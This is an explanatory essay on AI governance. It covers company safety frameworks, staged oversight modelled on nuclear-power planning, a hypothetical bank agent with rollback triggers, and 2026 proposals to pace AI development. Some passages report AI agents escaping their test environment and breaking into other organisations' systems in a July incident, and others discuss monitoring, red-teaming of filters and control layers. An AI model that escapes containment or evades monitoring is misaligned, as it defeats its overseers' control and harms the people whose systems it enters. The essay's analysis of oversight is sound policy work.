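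Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. In the 12 days between the two dates it could still have decided to keep them private. By early December, the model led other open-weight models on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Evidence for an open-weight release has to meet a higher standard, because the developer can't reverse the decision. The developer should test what the model can do after someone has tried to undo its safeguards. OpenAI did this before it published open-weight models in August 2025, by training one of them to be more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity. An equivalent test for Kimi would give the model the missing cyberattack material and measure how much of the 9.5 points it regained.

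Open weights also let researchers study the model and let a firm use it without sending confidential data to another company. These benefits may well outweigh the risks for most models. But once the weights are public, the only remaining controls belong to others, such as software companies that fix weaknesses and banks that enforce payment limits.

### Companies write the rules that bind them

In all three frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also sets the threshold, chooses the tests, judges the result and can change the rules. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

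Some of these changes were improvements. Anthropic originally required stricter safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive independently, but later concluded that these abilities were not dangerous enough to justify the safeguards. Keeping such a threshold would have been excess governance. If a company could never revise its framework, the framework would soon be as outdated as the Delaney Clause.

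It would help if someone without a commercial interest had to approve changes, and if a weaker rule applied only to models the company had not yet tested. Anthropic does part of this. Its board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, and Anthropic publishes a list of these changes. If the company justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trust can also demand an outside review.

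According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on capability and safeguards but only makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, outsiders have little say in who assesses these risks.

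### Tests that fall behind the models

Anthropic's first policy used a safety margin to allow for slow testing. It tested models each time their "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to raise an alarm while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level. A model that narrowly passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still have some of the margin left.

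This is a good design if developers can predict what a larger model will be able to do, but Anthropic found that it could not do this. It admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and it dropped the requirement. Good tests also take a long time. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

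The threshold for automated research was even harder to apply. One way it can be met is if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice its normal speed, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, so they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR examined an unredacted version and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the same ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 would mean an improvement of about 76 times, instead of 81 times for a factor of two. No test of AI progress is precise enough for a decision to depend on such a small difference.

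METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date the Risk Report covered. Readers could check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

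Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on any current model. Acting on a forecast is sensible when tests are slow, since past results can confirm an acceleration only after it has begun. But Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expected or when.

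For this threshold, Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, central records of all important AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It had already finished some of this work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters met its goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 target. The plan does not require the company to stop. Even the two promises to delay may not apply yet, because they depend on whether Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and on what its rivals are doing.

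Thresholds are still useful when tests are slow and uncertain. Because of these limits, developers have reason to apply safeguards once they can no longer rule a danger out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, and to build those safeguards beforehand. However, the more burdensome the safeguards are, the more tempted a developer will be to treat an unclear result as evidence of safety.

### When a rival goes first

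All three companies allow themselves to do less if their competitors do less. A careful company without this exception might lose its customers and influence to a careless one, leaving the public no safer, but the exception also lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's commitments.

The damage an exception does depends on its wording. OpenAI says that before lowering its requirements it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's second promise to delay is more fragile because it needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are five competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of showing that its safeguards are strong, the chance that all five do so is 33%.

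A rival's recklessness is also a better excuse for some actions than for others. If another developer has published a model that can help people attack computer networks, releasing a similar model with good filters may add little danger. But the rival's release doesn't justify leaving a company's own agents unmonitored during tests, or giving a more powerful model weak protection against theft. Developers could make exceptions only for safeguards that a rival's release has made pointless.

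Anthropic itself thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, with different countries using similar standards. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of the excuse for competitor exceptions. It would have to apply internationally, because a developer that publishes its weights in one country makes them available everywhere.

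## How to plan technology and governance as one schedule

A gate, such as a capability threshold in a laboratory's safety framework, can hold an AI system back until its oversight is ready. But if nobody starts preparing that oversight until the system reaches the gate, the system may be delayed for months.

In a joint plan, the people who build a system and the people who will oversee it agree in advance on a series of stages and on what each group must finish before the next stage begins. If a piece of governance work will take a long time, they start it early, sometimes before the technology exists. They also decide what would send the system back a stage.

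### How countries prepare for nuclear power

Governments that want their first nuclear power plant have had a plan like this to follow since 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sets safety standards, publishes the plan. The latest edition is *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024). The work has three phases, each ending at a milestone.

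| | Milestone 1: ready to decide | Milestone 2: ready to seek bids or negotiate a contract | Milestone 3: ready to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | A first assessment of suitable reactors | Technical specifications for suppliers | A finished and tested plant |
| Operator | Options for who will own and run the plant | An owner that can manage the project and judge what suppliers offer | A company with the ability and the licence to run the plant |
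| Regulator | A plan for an independent regulator | A regulator that can issue licences and carry out inspections | A regulator that has licensed the plant and can keep enforcing the rules |

A country has to work on 19 "infrastructure issues" in every phase. They include the regulator, nuclear law, the electricity grid, staff training, emergency plans, radioactive waste and money. The IAEA warns that neglecting any of the 19 can cause costly delays or make the project fail.

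The milestones have no dates, and a country reaches each one by finishing the work. For large plants, the three phases together take at least 10 to 15 years.

Much of the governance work starts long before anyone needs it. The IAEA advises countries to fill senior posts at the regulator as early as possible in the second phase, years before there is a reactor to inspect. Countries should also settle their approach to safety rules early in that phase, because it may affect which reactor they buy.

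A government can invite outside experts to review its progress. It first assesses itself on all 19 issues, then the experts check the results and make recommendations. The government decides whether to follow them, and it can ask the agency not to publish the report, according to IAEA (2018). The experts can identify gaps, but only the country's own regulator can stop the plant from operating.

### The schedule in the United Arab Emirates

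The United Arab Emirates (UAE) followed this approach when it built the Barakah nuclear plant in Abu Dhabi. The dates below come mainly from ENEC's *The UAE Peaceful Nuclear Energy Program*, a brochure from the state company that owns the plant, and World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*, an industry body's history of the programme.

| Date | The first reactor | Its oversight and staff |
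|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | | The government publishes its nuclear policy |
| September–October 2009 | | The UAE creates a regulator and adopts a nuclear law |
| December 2009 | The UAE chooses a South Korean consortium to build four reactors | |
| December 2010 | | ENEC applies for a construction licence |
| January 2011 | | An IAEA team reports on the country's preparations |
| July 2012 | Construction begins | The regulator issues the construction licence |
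| May 2016 | | ENEC and its Korean partner set up Nawah, the company that will run the plant |
| March 2018 | Construction ends | |
| July 2019 | | The regulator certifies the first 15 reactor operators |
| February 2020 | Fuel loading begins | The regulator issues the operating licence |
| August 2020 | The reactor starts supplying the grid | |

The UAE did not follow the order strictly. It sought bids by mid-2009, before its regulator existed, and the IAEA reviewed its readiness for a contract more than a year after it had chosen a builder. The IAEA team still found no major gaps in the 19 areas. Hiring experienced foreigners had helped the regulator get ready to receive a construction application just over a year after its founding. It then spent 18 months on that application, so construction did not begin until a working regulator had approved it.

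Nawah, the company that would run the plant, was not ready in time. In early 2018 it reviewed its own readiness, and the regulator responded with more than 400 adverse findings on technical, organisational and management matters. One underlying problem was that the Arabic and Korean speakers needed better English to work together. In March the president of South Korea and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi celebrated the reactor's completion. Two months later Nawah postponed fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020 to finish training its operators and obtain approvals, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*.

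The regulator did its job by holding back a finished reactor for almost two years, despite the reactor's cost and prestige. But a better schedule could have avoided some of the wait. The first certified operators had completed a three-year course, according to World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification*. For operators to be ready by the planned fuel loading in May 2018, the UAE would have had to start the course by May 2015, a year before it founded Nawah.

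Training alone might not have prevented the delay, since the findings covered much besides training. Still, at its normal output, the reactor would have generated about 17 terawatt-hours of electricity during the 21-month postponement, around a tenth of what the UAE generates in a year.

One country's experience can't show that this approach works better than the alternatives. By 2024 only two newcomers had followed it through to a working reactor, and nobody knows how they would have done without it. The UAE could also afford to hire foreign experts, which many countries can't. Barakah is better evidence about lead times, since it shows that training people can take longer than the remaining construction.

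### Rating several kinds of readiness together

A planner needs to know which part of a project is furthest behind. Technology readiness levels can't show this because they rate only the technology. Vik, Melås and colleagues (2021), in *Balanced readiness level assessment (BRLa)*, add scales for the market, regulation, social acceptance and organisation. They tried the method on 36 new farm technologies and on a system of virtual fences.

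Each scale runs from 1 to 9. Bruset gives the example, in *Now you can test whether new technology is ready to be used*, of a self-driving vehicle that potato growers have tested but that lacks the necessary permits. Its technology might be at level 7 and its market readiness at level 6, but its societal readiness is only 4. More engineering would not get the vehicle into use, so the developer should work on the permits.

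The scores don't show how long that work will take. A permit at level 4 might need two weeks or two years, so a planner has to add a lead time to each score. The method also measures obstacles to using a product, not whether oversight is adequate, so an AI agent could score 9 for regulation in a country with no rules on agents.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) comes closer to measuring oversight. It suggests five criteria for military AI systems that recognise targets, steer drones or advise commanders. Browne is a US Air Force test pilot and programme manager, and Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University.

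| Criterion | What the assessors ask | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commanders' goals and limits? | A weapon looks for targets outside its authorised area |
| Justified confidence | Do tests under varied conditions give good reason to trust it? | A chatbot invents facts in 10% of trials |
| Governance | Can people monitor, correct and switch off the system? | Nobody has provided a "kill switch" |
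| Data readiness | Does the training data match the conditions of use? | A drone for winter use has learned only from summer images |
| Human readiness | Do the users know when to rely on it and when not to? | Operators accept every recommendation |

A system must meet every criterion before it is deployed, so excellent data can't make up for untrained operators. But Browne and Bailey accept that commanders with an urgent need might use a system that only partly meets one criterion, if they know about the shortfall and take steps to reduce the risk. A low score for alignment or confidence might rule out deployment altogether.

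Browne and Bailey don't specify who may grant an exception or when it expires. Without an expiry date, an urgent exception can easily become permanent. They also set no pass marks and report no trial on a real system, so their framework is most useful as a list of what to plan for.

Users need the real system or a good simulator to train on, so human readiness tends to lag behind the other criteria. Browne and Bailey recommend training at least the key staff before first use and the rest during early operation. This is reasonable if the system has little authority at first.

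### A bank's agent in four stages

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle complaints about wrong fees. The bank could increase the agent's authority in four stages, as in the table. The figures are invented, and a bank would have to set its own.

| Stage | Permitted authority | Required controls | Evidence before it starts | Trigger for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting | Read complaints, draft replies and suggest refunds | Staff send every reply; the agent can't reach the payment system | Good results on 500 old complaints | A draft contains another customer's data: switch the agent off |
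| 2. Proposing | Prepare refunds for an employee to approve | The payment system rejects any refund without approval | Three months of drafting, with under 2% of suggested refunds wrong | Over 2% wrong in a month, or staff approve planted errors: return to stage 1 |
| 3. Capped payments | Pay refunds of up to $200 each and $10,000 a day in total | The payment system enforces both caps; full logs; trained staff who can stop the agent | Independent testers fail to get past the caps, and staff stop the agent in a drill | A payment above a cap, missing logs, five errors in a weekly sample or a new model: return to stage 2 |
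| 4. Acting across systems | Also correct fees and update customer records | Separate permission for each task; a person approves changes to contact or bank details; staff can undo every other change | Six months at stage 3, and a successful drill in undoing changes | An action outside its permissions, or a change that staff can't undo: return to stage 2 |

Each stage produces evidence for the next, but the evidence is incomplete. At stage 2, a customer who invents a complaint still has to get past an employee. Once people learn that the agent pays small claims by itself, some may send it dozens of false claims for $199. The independent testers should therefore try submitting such claims before stage 3 begins. If they miss something and false claims go unnoticed from Friday to Sunday, the daily cap limits the bank's loss to $30,000.

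Some rollback triggers are simple to set. For example, a single payment above a cap shows that the control has failed. Triggers based on error rates are harder to set because the rates vary by chance. Suppose the agent normally gets 0.5% of refunds wrong, and staff check a random sample of 400 each week. They will find two errors on average, but in about one week in 19 they will find five or more even though the agent's underlying error rate hasn't changed. A trigger of five would cause nearly three false alarms a year.

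The bank could raise the trigger to eight, which would cause a false alarm only about once in 17 years. But if the agent's error rate tripled, the staff would have about a 26% chance of noticing in any given week, compared with 71% for a trigger of five. The lower trigger is probably better because a false alarm does little harm. After one, the agent keeps working at stage 2, and employees approve its refunds until someone finds the cause.

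This works only if the bank still has those employees. If the agent pays 400 refunds a day and each approval takes three minutes, a return to stage 2 creates 20 hours of work a day, enough for about three people. A bank that has moved them all to other jobs can't roll back without leaving customers unpaid, so managers will hesitate. The plan should name the people who would take over, and they should practise occasionally.

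### Scheduling the third stage

Suppose the agent is at stage 2 and engineers need three months to make it ready for capped payments. The bank also needs four months to build the logging system, after which independent testers need three months to test the logs and other controls. Staff training takes five months and can happen at the same time. If all the work starts together, the earliest date for stage 3 is

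max(3, 4 + 3, 5) = 7 months.

The agent is then technically ready in month 3, but its oversight isn't ready until month 7. The bank can avoid this four-month wait by starting the governance work earlier. In the table, month 0 is when the engineers start.

| Task | Duration | Everything starts together | Governance starts early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the agent | 3 months | Months 0 to 3 | Months 0 to 3 |
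| Building the logs | 4 months | Months 0 to 4 | Months −4 to 0 |
| Independent testing | 3 months | Months 4 to 7 | Months 0 to 3 |
| Staff training | 5 months | Months 0 to 5 | Months −2 to 3 |
| Earliest start of stage 3 | | Month 7 | Month 3 |

Logging and testing decide the date because one has to follow the other and together they take longest. If the engineers finish in one month instead of three, the bank still has to wait until month 7 under the first schedule. Hiring more trainers wouldn't help either. But if the bank builds the logs in three months instead of four, stage 3 can start a month sooner. A manager who wants the agent earlier should therefore fund the logs before the agent.

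A weakness of the early schedule is that the testers finish when the engineers do. The testers can check the caps and logs on the stage 2 version, but that doesn't show how the finished agent will behave, so some tests have to wait for it. If those tests take two weeks, stage 3 starts in the middle of month 4, still much earlier than the end of month 7. The trainers have a similar problem and could start with a simulator.

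Starting early also means spending money on an agent that might never be good enough for stage 3. The bank can safely build the logs first because they would still be useful at stage 2. It has more reason to delay training that staff would use only at stage 3. If the bank can't start early, it can keep using the agent at stage 2 while it waits, whereas the finished reactor at Barakah produced no electricity until it had a licence.

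### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear power and AI both need independent inspectors and trained operators, and an organisation can't hire or train enough of them in the last few weeks before they are needed. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

Reactors change slowly, so when the UAE based its construction application on the safety analysis for two similar reactors in South Korea, it could expect that analysis to remain largely relevant. The operating licence lasts up to 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. The bank's evidence, however, can go out of date as soon as the developer replaces the model behind its agent. The new model may be better on average but still fail at something the old one did well.

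At the rate METR measured, the length of task that agents can finish grows almost fourfold in seven months, so by then the bank will probably want a different model from the one it started with.

A country new to nuclear power usually has one regulator for safety and security, which can refuse to let the operator load fuel. Most places have no equivalent regulator for AI. A bank may answer to financial supervisors and data protection authorities, but it normally doesn't need a licence for each new version of an agent. An administrator can also give an agent access to payments in a few minutes, without any physical step like loading fuel. The bank has to create its own barrier, for example by making the payment system reject the agent's requests until two named people have approved the new stage.

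AI is easier to plan for in one way, because the bank can give it authority in small steps and withdraw that authority almost at once, so the bank can learn from mistakes that cost $200. A bank should copy the IAEA's habit of preparing people and institutions early, but not its assumption that evidence will stay valid for years.

### Retesting after updates

Browne and Bailey warn that an AI system that was ready when it entered service can become "un-ready" after retraining. They suggest that developers rerun automated tests whenever they update a model. For the bank, a change to the agent's instructions, tools or permissions can matter as much as a new model, so the plan should cover those changes too.

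It isn't practical to repeat everything each time. Suppose a new model arrives every U months, and the agent has to return to stage 2 for R months of retesting. The share of time it spends at stage 3 is then

1 − R/U.

If a new model arrives every four months and the bank repeats the full three-month test each time, the agent spends a quarter of its time at stage 3. With a two-week retest, it spends 87.5% of its time there. The bank can shorten the retest by preparing a large set of cases in advance, including false claims and attempts to get past the caps. Testers should replace some cases each time so nobody can tune the agent to pass them.

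A still better solution is to keep the old model at stage 3 while the new one works at stage 2, so that the agent loses no authority during the tests. The bank can do this only if the developer announces updates and keeps the old model available long enough, so it should put both conditions in the contract before stage 3 begins. If the old model turns out to have a serious security flaw, the bank may have to return to stage 2 anyway.

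The bank should match the size of the retest to the size of the change. Rewording a standard apology may need only the automated tests, whereas a new model or access to another system also needs independent testers. Someone other than the agent's developers should decide which kind of test a change requires, because developers are likely to see their own changes as minor. Some tests should also run on a regular schedule, since fraudsters can change their methods even if the agent stays the same.

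### Reserve time

The seven-month schedule assumes that the independent testers find nothing wrong, even though the bank hired them to find problems. If they discover that a customer can get past the daily cap by splitting a claim between two accounts, engineers might need a month to fix it and the testers another month to check the fix. Stage 3 would then start in month 9.

If the bank has already promised its customers month 7, its managers will be under pressure to call the problem minor. They can reduce that pressure by planning two months of reserve from the start and announcing month 9. They should keep the reserve for problems with safety and oversight, or the engineers may use it up before the tests begin.

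How much reserve time to plan depends on the organisation's experience. A bank that has tested five earlier systems can look up how long the repairs took, while a bank that has never tested one should allow more time than seems necessary. At Barakah, the companies planned to load fuel in August 2017, postponed it to 2018, and loaded it in 2020.

### Authority to stop

The plan also has to specify who can send the agent back a stage. The IAEA wants a nuclear regulator to have enough authority, staff and money, and to be free from political and commercial pressure. Browne and Bailey similarly prefer an independent team to assess military AI, because developers tend to be too optimistic about their own systems. A bank can follow the same principle by giving the power to send the agent back to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on it.

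That person must be able to act at once, because an alarm may go off at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when waiting for a committee to meet would take days. An employee on duty should be able to return the agent to stage 2 alone, without first proving that something is wrong. Restarting can be slower and require two people, one of them from outside the project, because an unnecessary stop delays some refunds but a premature restart could repeat the original failure.

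Employees may still hesitate to use this power, especially if they expect their manager to blame them for a false alarm. The bank can check for this with an unannounced drill in which a test version of the agent appears to exceed its cap. If the employee on duty spends 40 minutes trying to reach the project head for permission, the bank needs to change how it treats false alarms before it moves the agent to stage 3.

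## Slowing capability or speeding up governance

A bank can keep its complaints agent at an early stage until the logs work and the staff know how to stop it. But the bank can't make AI developers wait or prevent fraudsters from using the newest models. When oversight falls behind capability across a whole industry, people can narrow the gap by slowing the growth of capability, building oversight faster, or limiting what capable systems are allowed to access.

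Suppose banks need six months to build a shared system for detecting AI agents that pose as customers. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that agents can finish would grow by a factor of about 3.2 before the system is ready. Halving either the speed of progress or the building time would reduce that factor to 1.8. Under the third approach, which changes neither speed, the banks could refuse to let any customer's agent move money until the detection system works. This would limit the damage even if the agents became much more capable.

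A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, and oversight can't be ready until the people who do it are trained. Limits on agents' reach work only if the agents can't get around them, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general version of this idea in 2002, which he called "differential technological development". He argued that societies should try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the idea to AI.

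Suppose a tool that finds weaknesses in hospital software will appear in June, and a tool that repairs them in September, leaving hospitals exposed for three months. Delaying the first tool by three months or finishing the second three months sooner would remove that exposure. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that speeding up protection may be possible even where preventing the dangerous technology is too difficult. Speeding up protection also doesn't require rivals to agree on anything.

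In practice, it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. The same AI model, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can help both attackers and defenders. Research that makes agents follow instructions more reliably makes each agent safer, but it also gives companies a reason to use more agents and trust them with more.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later suggested that a society's wisdom and understanding of risks should grow faster than its technological power. Supporters of the 2026 pacing proposals similarly want people to understand and oversee AI systems better before those systems take over most of the work of building their successors.

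### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They want the ability to slow down later, but don't propose a slowdown now or explain how the tools would work. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted laboratories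 to start designing such tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for developers to slow down now. The essay gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

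Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant extent. Researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

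1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order, but the first makes the others easier. A company has little reason to slow down because of a rival's promise if nobody can check it. Embedded evaluators can examine how a company trains its models, test the finished product, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

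Outside researchers had only a few days to investigate the July incident, whereas evaluators already working inside OpenAI might have heard about the first warning in May, six weeks before the break-in.

Evaluators can lose their independence if the company they examine can choose and replace them. Anthropic's June policy framework, which Amodei introduced in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes measures against this. According to The Decoder, it would give developers six months to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a system of ratings and assignments to make it harder for them to pick the most lenient one.

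### Five principles for a law

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which quotes several of the proposals at length.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
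| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Make frontier models undergo tests by government agencies or outside organisations that the agencies license |
| Embedded evaluators | Extend the first step of the September plan to every frontier company |
| Speed limit | Stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days |
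| Pacing the frontier | Block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

The first three would strengthen oversight without directly slowing anything. The speed limit restricts reach and also slows capability, because it keeps companies from using a new model to build the next one. The last is a gate like those in the companies' own frameworks, but the government would enforce it.

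Amodei proposes a waiting period because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models to write code that filters training data, and few people worry about this. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without people taking part in the work or understanding it, and that successor might do the same. A waiting period gives people time to study each new model before it helps build another.

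The effect of a waiting period would depend on which models count as much more capable. If a company could release ten small improvements instead of one large one, it might never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, not with the previous version.

The AI Futures Project supports the first three principles and considers waiting periods promising. On the last principle, it would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Lifland argues that people will inevitably dispute whether a model is too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. A regulator can measure computing power without settling those disputes. But a cap restricts safe and dangerous research alike, and a company that found more efficient methods could still advance quickly.

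Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and doesn't want complying with it to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points despite criticising much of the rest.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI becomes, not how quickly it does so. On 23 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, set out the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

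According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman propose that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that alignment alone isn't enough, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding even if it shared their goals.

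This approach has an advantage over a waiting period of fixed length, because the limit would stay in place until developers had produced the evidence. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but that the company has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass. The proposal is therefore still too vague for any developer to fail the check. AISI's finding that many of the features that make models monitorable are weakening does suggest that monitoring is a sensible place to start.

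### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has taken several of these steps voluntarily. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. It mainly wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay.

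The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It calls this an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for the law. Two weeks might be enough for one standard METR evaluation but would leave little time to fix any problem it revealed.

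Embedded evaluators have begun working with Anthropic too. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley noted that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This could narrow the gap between capability and governance, because the same people would stop speeding up capability and start improving oversight.

### Is six weeks enough?

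A delay is most useful if someone can finish the missing control in the time it provides. For example, a six-week delay in training is most useful if a laboratory that starts building the control on the original training date can finish it within those six weeks.

| Time needed to finish the control | Weeks of training without it, no delay | Weeks of training without it, six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
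| 4 weeks | 4 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 6 | 0 |
| 6 months (26 weeks) | 26 | 20 |

A six-week delay solves the problem if the control is ready within that time. If the control takes six months, the delay removes less than a quarter of the unprotected time. This still gives thieves fewer weeks to steal the model, but a laboratory that then proceeds without the control leaves most of the risk in place.

The laboratory has better options for a control that takes six months. It could start the work 20 weeks earlier, so that a six-week delay is enough, or wait the full 26 weeks. It could also train the model on schedule but keep it on isolated computers, available to only a few people, until the control is ready.

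Lotz reports that Amodei has said Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. This matters more than the six-week figure, because a delay that lasts until the control works can't be too short. Embedded evaluators could confirm in January whether Anthropic has met its own standard.

The delay probably does much less to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic has delayed one large training run but not stopped its research. During those six weeks its staff can keep testing new methods on a smaller scale, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Losing two or three days out of 42 corresponds to progress at about 94% of its normal speed.

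The group made similar estimates for waiting periods. They are medians, and the uncertainty is large.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, a repeated 14-day wait therefore achieves more than a single six-week delay, because it applies to every new frontier model and holds back the models that would otherwise speed up research the most. The estimate for the longer wait is generous, since it assumes that companies apply the wait to every improvement, however small.

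These figures depend on the group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can measure well. The AI Futures Project also favours a much larger slowdown, so it has some interest in showing that small measures achieve little. But the basic point holds without the model, because a company that delays a training run while continuing its research loses less time than the delay lasts.

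Two to three days understates what the six weeks achieve. If the new security is ready in January, Anthropic will have protected its next model from the start of training, which was the main purpose. But a government or a bank that needs six more months to prepare for stronger AI has gained almost nothing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the layers:

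1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

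The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements and states no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text leaves open turning the measures into law.

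Unlike the companies' safety frameworks, the accord has no capability trigger. Its four layers are the same for a modest new model as for one that can break into almost any network. One advantage is that nobody has to prove that a model has crossed a threshold before the company needs an auditor. The layers also apply during training, before a condition on release would take effect.

If the companies had followed the accord earlier, it might have helped with the July incident. A team responsible for checking the controls could have noticed that OpenAI did not, by default, monitor the models it was testing. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. With the board committee in place, independent directors could have received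 such warnings directly and asked why nobody had acted on them.

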